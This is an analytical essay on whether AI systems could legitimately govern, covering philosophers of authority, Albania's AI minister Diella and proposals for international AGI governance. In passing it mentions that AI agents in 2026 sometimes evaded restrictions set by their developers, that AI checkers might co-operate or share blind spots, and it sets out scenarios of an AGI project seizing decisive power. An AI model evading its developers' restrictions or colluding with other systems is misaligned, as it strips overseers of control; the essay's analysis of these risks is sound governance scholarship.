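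Raz's account explains why it can be reasonable to obey someone whose reasoning you don't follow. It also limits authority to the subjects and people for which his condition holds. An AI might have authority over a farmer about water but not over a hydrologist who knows the river better. Raz also accepted that on some matters, such as whom to marry, deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. The farmer also needs reason to believe that the system does better. A few seasons of measurements could provide that for weekly water limits, but not for forecasts for 2060 or for weighing jobs against trout.

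### Why being right may not be enough

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them authority over anyone. A dietitian may know what you should eat and still have no right to control your diet. Defenders of Raz can answer that people should decide for themselves what to eat, whereas somebody has to divide up a river. Estlund's argument still applies to the choice of who divides it, which he thinks must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view among the people who have to obey.

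Estlund uses this to reject epistocracy, or rule by those who know more. Well-educated people might be better informed on average, but they might also share unidentified biases, so others could reasonably refuse to be ruled by them. The same worry applies to AI. A few companies train the leading models on overlapping data, and good results on every known test would not rule out bias on untested matters. Jason Brennan, the best-known recent defender of epistocracy, argues that incompetent voters have no right to impose their choices on others. If he is right, the same argument would probably disqualify the educated voters he favours once an AI knew more than they did.

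Robert Dahl argued against guardianship, the idea, dating back to Plato, that a specially qualified minority should rule. Guardians would need technical knowledge, sound moral judgement and the virtue to serve the public rather than themselves, and Dahl thought no identifiable group had ever shown that it had all three. Many decisions also mix facts with values, so technical experts have no special claim to make them. Advanced AI may well have the technical knowledge, which would remove the part of Dahl's critique that depends on human ignorance.

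Virtue is much harder to establish. Whoever trains an AI can shape its advice by choosing its data and what to reward, and could do this for thousands of councils at once, even if the AI itself has no family to enrich. The trainers may also fail to get the behaviour they want. In 2026, AI agents sometimes evaded restrictions that their developers had placed on them. That doesn't show that such systems are malicious, but it counts against trusting them as guardians, because a guardian must above all stay within its mandate when nobody can make it do so.

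Philip Pettit's objection would apply even to an AI that made perfect decisions. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has an uncontrolled power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. A slave with a kind master may never be beaten, but is still unfree because everything depends on the master staying kind. Townspeople governed by an AI they can't contest or switch off would also be unfree, however good its decisions, because they would depend on it continuing to decide well. If the AI is only a tool that applies fixed rules, the domination comes from whoever controls the rules. In either case, people would need to share control over the AI, and retraining it to be kinder would not be a substitute.

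Many political philosophers, following John Rawls, also require governments to justify their power with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. A government could meet this requirement by explaining that it lowered the limit this week because the river's flow has fallen and the trout are spawning, if that is the real explanation, but not by simply citing the model's recommendation.

### Rost's six tests

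Tony Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues that these theories all assume, without stating it, that rulers and ruled think in roughly comparable ways. Pettit's citizens must be able to recognise arbitrary interference, Raz's must be able to judge an authority's record, and Rawls's must be able to follow its reasons. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) sets six tests to find out what happens if this assumption fails, and applies them first to existing institutions.

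| Test | Existing case | What Rost finds there | A superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: does it have the right to govern? | COMPAS, a risk score for criminal sentencing | Partial failure, because the developer kept the formula secret | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability: must it explain itself and face consequences? | Central banks | Largely passes | Depends on technical progress |
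| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Worked while social pressure was strong | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination: can people contest it effectively? | European Commission | Many checks but too little political contest | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity: does it stay within a necessary task? | National parliaments' objections to EU drafts | Weak, because the Commission may keep its draft | Fails, but better design might help |
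| Resilience: can the wider system survive its failure? | Financial regulation since 2008 | Improved, but with weak enforcement | Fails, but better design might help |

Central banks show how experts can hold power while remaining under political control. They publish minutes, their heads testify to legislators, and politicians choose their successors. These checks work separately, so a legislator who can't follow the minutes can still see that inflation missed its target and vote for a new head.

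COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, shows a milder version of the problem with AI. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consult the score but not treat it as decisive, and required warnings about its limits. The company kept the formula secret. Rost calls this opacity, because people could have understood the formula if the company had disclosed it. Incomprehensibility is worse, because nobody could follow the reasoning even with full access to it.

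The superintelligent authority in the last column would be a system far more capable than any person or institution at most of the work of government. Rost assumes favourable conditions, in which it has one defined task, such as checking compliance with a treaty, and national and local governments keep all their other powers. People can suspend or dissolve it, its mandate needs regular renewal, and it is at least trying to do its job.

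An AI system that outperforms citizens at everything would still fail four tests if it held authority. Citizens could not assess its reasons, so its authority would not be legitimate. They also could not effectively contest its decisions, so they would be subject to domination. Its task would tend to grow, because legislatures would give it more work after it did the first job well, it would step in during crises, and related problems would make the limits of its mandate less clear. Finally, if everyone relied on a single system, its failure could cause much else to fail.

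Rost thinks institutional design could address the last two failures. Constitutional limits, crisis procedures agreed in advance and an independent body to rule on boundaries might limit the mandate. Several AI systems that check each other might remove the single point of failure. Legitimacy and non-domination would need new theory about what justification and control mean when people can't keep up with their ruler. Rost also expects the checks to fail together, because minutes, testimony and dismissal are all useless if overseers can't tell good performance from bad.

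### Does the argument go through?

One objection is that Rost assumes the conclusion, because a test that requires citizens to understand their rulers will fail any ruler defined as beyond understanding. Rost replies that the framework isn't biased, since it gives varied results for existing institutions. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligent one could ever have passed. The result is better read as a conditional claim that if we keep these democratic commitments, we can't also accept binding rule by something we can't understand. A supporter of AI rule would then have to say which commitment to give up.

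The weakest premise is that a system limited to reasons people can follow would lose its advantage. Finding a good answer is often much harder than checking one. An AI might search billions of schedules for releasing water from the dams along a river and find one that leaves no town short. Nobody could repeat the search, but each town could check its own supply, and everyone could see who gave up water and argue about whether that was fair. For problems like this, the AI keeps most of its advantage and citizens can still follow the reasons for the decision. They can't when the answer rests on a long forecast or on trade-offs that nobody can state simply.

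The framework is also very strict, since it rules out any proposal that fails even one of its six tests. Rost concedes that existing bodies don't satisfy all six perfectly. The European Commission might also fail, so a fairer question is whether an AI authority would do better or worse than the institution it replaced.

Non-domination is the hardest part of the argument to answer because it doesn't depend on whether people understand the AI. The council can hardly use its legal right to override the water system if the only people who could set a limit by hand have retired. It could keep the right usable by having staff set the limit themselves for one week every quarter. Some of their decisions would be worse than the AI's, and the practice would become harder to defend as the AI improved.

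Could other AIs help people keep up? Rost's main case contains only one system, and Rost accepts that several with different aims might change the analysis. Suppose three AIs check the water system, and each catches 80% of its dangerous mistakes. If they work independently, all three miss a mistake only 0.8% of the time:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

But suppose that 10% of the mistakes lie in a blind spot that all three share, perhaps because they learned from the same data. Together they would then miss about 10.7% of mistakes. Adding more checkers of the same kind could never bring this below 10%, so having different kinds of checkers matters much more than having many.

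As with rival forecasts, residents could focus on the step where the town's AI and the company's AI disagree, such as how fast the aquifer refills. This is a promising answer to the problem of reasons, although each side's AI might be better at persuading than at informing. When all the AIs agree, residents have no dispute to follow and can't easily tell whether the agreement comes from shared knowledge, shared error or co-operation between the systems.

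Whether AI checkers reduce domination depends largely on who owns them. If one company supplies them all, the town remains under that company's power. If the town, a trade union and a court each control a different system, and each can refuse to go along, people share real power over the result. So other AIs weaken Rost's argument but don't defeat it. They could justify defaults in narrow areas where people can check results quickly and still do the job themselves, but not binding authority over what a society should value.

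### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, the government's purchases from private companies. Rama promised it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible".

Diella holds no legal office. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, and the decree listing the new cabinet did not include Diella. An earlier decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?* reports the Presidency's explanation that this decree gave Rama a function and did not appoint Diella. Rama should therefore answer for anything the system does, although the Lowy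 Institute, an Australian think tank, notes a worry that politicians will "blame the bot".

Diella's actual work has been modest. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's public services website, where it issued more than 36,000 official documents, according to DESIblitz, a British online magazine. In procurement, it was supposed to help officials draft tender terms, set conditions for bidders, fix a maximum price and check documents. A human expert would sign off each stage, so its output would be advice, the first rung of the ladder.

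Rama has since described something closer to the third. At a 2026 press conference published by the Albanian Government, he said Diella would also review and evaluate bids "quickly, accurately, and impartially", and that anyone with an objection could have the process reviewed manually. Diella's evaluation would therefore be a default, standing unless somebody complained. That autumn, however, the government said in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* that humans would still make the decisions. By then it had 450 pages of technical specifications and was ready to start building the system. The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

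Diella has no record yet of evaluating tenders. According to the government's own figures, contracts awarded without competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. The fall came before the AI system, so ordinary reforms may have achieved much of what Rama promised from Diella.

IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors have charged the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella over rigged tenders. The contracts do not include Diella's development, and the investigation continues. Still, the case weakens the argument that Diella is impartial. Rama has said that Diella has no cousins, meaning that it has no relatives to favor, but the people who choose its data do. The political scientist Lutfi Dervishi, quoted in Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister*, worries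 that a corrupt system could give Diella manipulated data or filter out information.

Before Diella evaluates any live bids, independent auditors could run it on old tenders that courts have found to be rigged, mixed with honest ones, and publish how many of the rigged ones it flags. They would need to choose the tenders without telling the agency.

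## Consent of states, enforcement and the risk of world tyranny

No government can order another to stop training an AI model, although Albania's can switch off its own AI minister, Diella, at any time. A global body could give such orders only if states joined it, obeyed it and funded it, and the states with the most advanced AI would give up the most by joining. A body strong enough to overrule those states might also be too strong for anyone else to resist.

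### Joining, obeying and paying

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and no world police force exists to make a powerful state comply. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by backing armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States rejected the ruling, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply.

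Strong states also have financial leverage. The United States and China are together responsible for paying about 42% of the UN's regular budget, so a body that both opposed would have to find much of its funding elsewhere.

States keep most of their promises, often because they would lose something by breaking them. If a country ignored international aviation safety standards, others could close their airports to its airlines. An international body without an army can have some power if its members control something outsiders want.

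### Why the leading AI power might refuse

Suppose a treaty would limit how fast countries develop AI, and only two countries can build the most powerful systems. The table shows how the leading country might value each outcome. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers mean outcomes it prefers.

| The leader's choice | Rival keeps to the limits | Rival ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the limits | 6 | 0 |
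| Refuse them | 8 | 4 |

A state does better by refusing whether its rival accepts the treaty (8 rather than 6) or refuses it (4 rather than 0). If the rival has similar payoffs, both refuse and get 4 each, although they would get 6 each if both accepted. The strongest state is the hardest to recruit, because if it felt sure of winning the race, it might value the race at 7 and prefer it even to a treaty that everyone obeyed.

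The zero applies to a leader that slows down alone and loses its lead. Guterres similarly warned in September that isolated pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Other countries could change the leader's choice by restricting trade. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, wants access to markets to depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security. Eighteen heads of state and government have signed it, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Losing markets might reduce the value of refusing by 3 points, to 5 if the rival kept to the limits or 1 if it cheated. The leader would then accept if it thought the rival was more than 50% likely to keep to them. If inspectors also exposed a cheating rival early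 enough for the leader to catch up, accepting might be worth 2 instead of 0 in the second column, and the leader should accept whether or not it expected the rival to cheat.

Fear of the technology helps, but two frightened governments can still keep racing. Suppose the leader believes that a race by either country carries a 10% chance of a disaster worth −40. The value of racing alone then falls from 8 to 3.2, so the leader would rather accept the limits if the rival does. But if the rival races, the leader faces the same danger whatever it does, and racing is still better (−0.4, against −4 for accepting the limits).

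MacAskill (2026), in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, lists ways for allies to win over the United States. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Allies could share the cost, supply talented researchers and give the American project priority for advanced chips. They could also threaten to withhold the machines that make those chips, or to build a rival system. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to act differently if they believe AGI is close.

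The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that trade pressure can work. It restricted members' trade in those chemicals with outsiders, and every UN member eventually joined. But substitutes for the chemicals soon became available, while a government asked to slow its most advanced AI has no obvious substitute.

### What governments have agreed so far

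In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI by consensus. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments and others, in the UN's words, "share best practices and lessons learned". Both mandates exclude military uses, and neither body can make binding rules.

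Nearly 170 states took part in the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Guterres said 111 of them had never before joined any discussion on AI. On the opening day, the panel presented a preliminary report, warning that safeguards were not keeping up with what AI can do, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, finds little common ground in the participants' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance based on human rights law, while the statement from the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, did not mention human rights. The statements also offered little on which forum should handle risks to peace and security. The most promising shared theme was access to the technology.

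The Dialogue's main product was an 18-page summary by its two co-chairs. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including everyone gives the process its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum that all participants will accept. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in May 2027, are supposed to work towards "common understandings", which would still not be binding.

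Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by credible, independent oversight. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and help for countries that lack the means to apply them. The next day he told the Security Council that companies must also be accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His term ends in December, so his successor will have to pursue these proposals.

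The United States has been openly hostile to much of the international effort to govern AI. In September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the meeting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that China took the opposite position. In the United States, Donald Trump had technology executives sign an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation.

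*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two leading powers held their first AI dialogue in September, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. That month they also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). They reached no binding agreement, and *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) says Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is".

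At Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders of the United States and China agreed on "minimum guardrails". They discussed superintelligence without agreeing on what the word meant. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the summit, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But it doesn't let either side inspect the other, so the second column of the payoff table changes little.

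### Treaties are slower than AI

| Treaty | Negotiations began | Text agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 1986 | 1987 | 1989 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 |
| Law of the Sea Convention | 1973 | 1982 | 1994 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1994 | 1996 | Not yet |

The best AI forecasting systems went from well behind human professionals to level with them in about two years, so even the fastest treaty in the table would have left governments regulating outdated systems. A strict entry rule can also keep a treaty from taking effect at all. The test-ban treaty must be ratified by 44 named states before it takes effect, and several, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

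Guterres's deadline is ambitious but has a precedent. Diplomats drafted the Montreal Protocol in about nine months, helped by an earlier framework convention and by the small number of companies that made the chemicals it regulated. Similarly, only a few companies build the most capable AI.

The protocol's members can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind every member without another round of ratification. An AI treaty could use the same method to update which models need testing. Members would have to trust the voting rule, though, because it could bind them to limits they had voted against.

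Another idea is to prepare in advance. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a convention that would begin when AI reached agreed levels of capability. The United States would pause its most advanced development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is a ninth of the time the Montreal negotiators took, so most of the text would have to be written beforehand. Forethought is unsure whether enforcement would work.

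### How an AGI project could become a world government

All this assumes that governments have time to choose a global authority. MacAskill and Hadshar, whose note also proposes fixed voting weights so that nobody could gain votes by copying AI citizens, argue that one could emerge without anyone choosing it. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. If developers can make an AGI do what they intend, the first project to build one must decide whose instructions it follows. The obvious answer is the project's own governing board.
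2. AGI might then improve AI research so quickly that it soon leads to superintelligence. This feedback is called an intelligence explosion.
3. The project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world. It might automate nearly the whole economy, raise a robot army, disarm other states without bloodshed or sabotage their AI.
4. The project could still share its power, for example by releasing its models, but it would be free not to.

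They present this as a possibility worth taking seriously, not a prediction. The second and third steps depend heavily on how fast AI improves. Suppose AI capability could be measured on one scale and a rival is six months behind. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. A modest lead can become overwhelming, but only if progress is extremely fast and the rival can't copy the leader's advances. MacAskill has since become more inclined to think that an explosion driven by software alone would be relatively muted.

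The first step also has critics, including one reader who replied that AGI means AI takeover in any case, because even obedient systems would soon turn their masters into something no longer human. If people lose control of AI, it hardly matters who sat on the project's board. This is a reason to delay AGI, but it doesn't help us choose between boards if someone builds AGI that people can control.

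MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely project to end up ruling, because its government can monitor it and seize it by force. They would still prefer a government-led project from the start, since company boards were never designed to govern political power. Another reader objected that officials would run AGI for their own benefit just as executives would. This reader pointed out that elected governments have been tested, but never when a few people could seize so much power so quickly. The reader preferred to train AI across many small computers with many owners, but accepted that this may not be possible yet.

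### A few democracies or the whole world

MacAskill and Hadshar favour a coalition of democracies, although giving everyone a vote seems natural if the project might end up governing everyone. They stress that they are considering only this scenario, not every reason for or against a joint project.

They think the United States would never give up enough power for a global democracy, so pressing for one might lead it to build AGI alone. Kratsios's speech makes this plausible. Miller also doubts that strangers in a world electorate could trust each other enough, and a coalition would need less of that trust.

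The US share would be large even in a coalition. MacAskill's detailed plan copies Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network.

| Who holds shares | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries that agree not to train the most advanced models | 10% |
| Other buyers (companies get no votes) | 23% |

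The United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major ones, such as what values to give the AI or whether to release it, would need the support of two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, any four could block a decision. These nine countries contain about 9% of the world's people. India, with 18%, would get roughly 1% of the votes, about the threshold for a seat on the board, unless it bought more. MacAskill calls the arrangement "unrepresentative and unjust" to most people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to limit American control.

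MacAskill and Hadshar next argue that global democracy would add little. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a 100-million-fold increase, while going from several hundred million to eight billion is only about a tenfold increase. They compare multiples because they value diversity of moral views and expect it to grow with each multiplication. They add that animals, digital minds and future people would have no vote under either system.

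On this counting method, replacing one ruler with a committee of 100 would bring twice the benefit of extending the vote from the coalition to all humanity, because it multiplies the number of people with a say by 100. Few people would accept rule by 100 strangers on that basis. The argument also leaves out consent. A translator in a non-member country may share the moral views of many Canadians and still object to having no say.

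Their most controversial argument is that global democracy might bring in more support for authoritarian rule. They cite a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of military rule or a strong leader for their country, compared with 31% in the eight countries they think most likely to join a project.

The countries match those in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which reports a median of 31% across all 24 countries. The 64% is probably an average weighted by population. India, where 85% approved of at least one of the two systems, has over two-fifths of the people in the surveyed countries. The argument therefore has some force against one person, one vote, but little against giving countries equal votes.

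Even the weighted figure is weak evidence of how people would vote on a world government. Pew asked people about their own country and let them approve of several systems at once. When it asked them to suggest ways to improve their democracy, no more than 1% in any country proposed replacing it with an undemocratic system. The survey left out most of the world's countries, including China.

MacAskill and Hadshar support the coalition with a simple model as well. Suppose each democracy has a 20% chance of a leader who would try to turn the project into an autocracy, and four such leaders would have to co-operate. If the chances are independent, the risk is

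0.2^4 = 0.0016

or 0.16%, compared with 20% for a single country. But democracies influence one another. If there is a 5% chance of a shared crisis or movement that puts such leaders in power in all four, the risk is at least 5%, about thirty times higher. And under MacAskill's voting shares, a single American leader could control every ordinary decision. The protection depends on which decisions count as major and on the other founders being able to enforce their votes.

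One reader's reply to the note goes further, arguing that the member countries' politics might merge into a single contest for global power, with a single point of failure, because people often agree more with some foreigners than with their opponents at home. The reader would design global governance to survive several failures at once, especially related ones.

The coalition's first arrangement would be temporary. MacAskill's draft treaty requires a permanent agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. Intelsat is a somewhat encouraging precedent. It began in 1964 under interim agreements, with the United States holding about 61% of the votes, and the permanent agreements that replaced them in 1973 reduced American control. But the United States needed other countries to receive its satellite calls. A government with a decisive advantage in AI might not need other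 countries, and could ignore the expiry date.

### The fear of a world tyranny

Immanuel Kant warned against a universal monarchy in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a "soulless despotism" would crush people's better impulses and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a voluntary league of free states, whose rivalry would keep any one from dominating.

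Modern writers worry less about a world government collapsing than about lock-in, in which one set of rulers or values stays in power so long that nobody can undo it. AI could give a distant government the reach Kant thought it would lack, by monitoring everyone and enforcing laws cheaply. Past dictatorships ended or softened for reasons that might no longer apply.

| What weakened a dictatorship | Example | Under a world government with advanced AI |
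|---|---|---|
| People left | East Germans escaped through Hungary in 1989 | There is nowhere else to go |
| Outsiders defeated it | The Allies defeated Nazi Germany in 1945 | There are no outsiders |
| Soldiers changed sides | Romania's army joined the uprising in 1989 | Robot forces might obey every order |
| The ruler died | Soviet repression eased after Stalin's death in 1953 | AI could go on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes |

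Only the first two rows depend on the government covering the whole world. The other two apply to any dictatorship with the same technology, so keeping states separate would not prevent AI tyranny, but it would leave people somewhere to escape to, and free countries would show that another way of living was possible.

A world government could also make a mistake everywhere at once. Suppose a new policy has a 10% chance of failing badly. If one authority imposes it on ten regions, there is a 10% chance that all ten suffer. If each region chooses its own policy with the same chance of failure, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. On average, one region fails, and the others can help it and learn from its mistake.

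The arithmetic changes when one region's failure harms everybody. If ten separate projects each have a 10% chance of causing a worldwide disaster, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

A single project with the same odds would carry a risk of 10%. Variety is therefore a good reason to leave schools, taxes and most law to separate states, but a poor reason to let each state decide how safely to build AI that could harm everyone. However, a single project's risk might rise above 10%, because bureaucracy could make it careless and it would have no competitors to learn from.

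MacAskill and Hadshar point out that countries outside an AGI project might cut corners on safety, steal its models or attack its data centres if they expected it to rule them. They therefore propose that the project offer outsiders a share of the benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Such promises are hard to make credible, because outsiders would have to rely on the restraint of a project that may soon be able to break them.

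### Safeguards and what they cost

Dividing power is the most familiar safeguard. The body that inspects data centres could be barred from owning models or commanding soldiers, and a separate court could hear complaints against it. MacAskill also proposes encrypting the project's trained models and dividing the pieces among the founding countries, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds to agree. Half the computers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres with a switch.

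Giving each founder such a switch makes a takeover harder but a needless shutdown more likely. If each of nine switches had a 5% chance per year of being misused or hacked, this would happen to at least one of them in about 37% of years. That risk may be acceptable for a system that could seize the world, but not if hospitals on every continent depend on the same computers. MacAskill suspects the United States would not accept the switches and suggests giving each founder ownership of a fixed part of the computing hardware instead.

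A reader of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* objected that a joint project would spread dangerous technology among its members. The reply was that limited membership and strict security could reduce the problem, and that some spread is desirable because it prevents one country from holding all the power.

Expiry dates put the burden on those who want a power to continue. The global body's authority could lapse after ten years unless, for instance, three-fifths of members voted to renew it. But it might then lapse during a crisis because members were too divided to renew it. A short automatic extension with reduced powers would lessen this risk.

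Exit rights are the hardest to reconcile with enforcement, because members are most likely to leave when the rules matter most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave after three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In 2025 five European states bordering Russia decided to leave the treaty banning landmines because they felt threatened.

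One compromise is to let a state leave the body but not keep what it gained there. Inspections could continue for several years after the state gave notice, and it could lose the chips it had bought as a member. The body's mandate could also be kept so narrow that states would rarely want to leave. A government would have less reason to leave a body that only tested the most powerful models than one that also set taxes.

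Small states may need a different kind of exit. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. The switch would protect Barbados from the company's service but not from an accident elsewhere, and using it would disrupt banks and hospitals if they relied on those models.

### Routes to binding power

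A global body for AI could acquire power in several ways.

| Route | Who must agree | Whom the result binds |
|---|---|---|
| Docking a citizens' assembly | The official body that receives its advice | Nobody, though that body may have to reply |
| Treaty among willing states | Each state that joins | Those states |
| Security Council resolution | Nine of fifteen members, with no veto | Every UN member |
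| UN Charter amendment | Two-thirds of the General Assembly, then ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent Council members | Every UN member |

Docking, which the Citizens' Track is trying to arrange for AI, is the easiest option to start. It changes what leaders hear but leaves a leading power's incentives to refuse in place. But if assemblies in many countries agreed, they could make it politically easier for governments to sign something stronger.

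Willing states could act without waiting for the rest. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister have issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. States could also start with a framework convention, as CIGI's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes. Such a treaty usually sets out general aims and leaves firm duties to later protocols, as the ozone agreements did. Members could then offer outsiders access to their markets if they met the same standards. The weakness is that the countries where companies train the most capable models may stay out. If the government of such a country never signed, inspectors would have no right to enter its training sites, and members could only refuse to buy what companies trained there.

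A Charter amendment would bind every UN member but is very unlikely. It would need 129 of today's 193 members to approve and ratify it, and the United States or China could stop it by not ratifying. Members have amended the Charter only a few times, mainly to enlarge the UN's councils, and have never removed the permanent members' veto.

The Security Council could move much faster under its existing powers if it found that AI threatened international peace. In September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it required every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism. France argued at the September 2026 meeting that advanced AI falls within the Council's responsibilities because it makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. The United States and China could agree to such a resolution after a serious accident, when they valued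 racing less. But a rule made this way would bind the translator's government without its vote, and the five permanent members could veto any attempt to enforce it against themselves.
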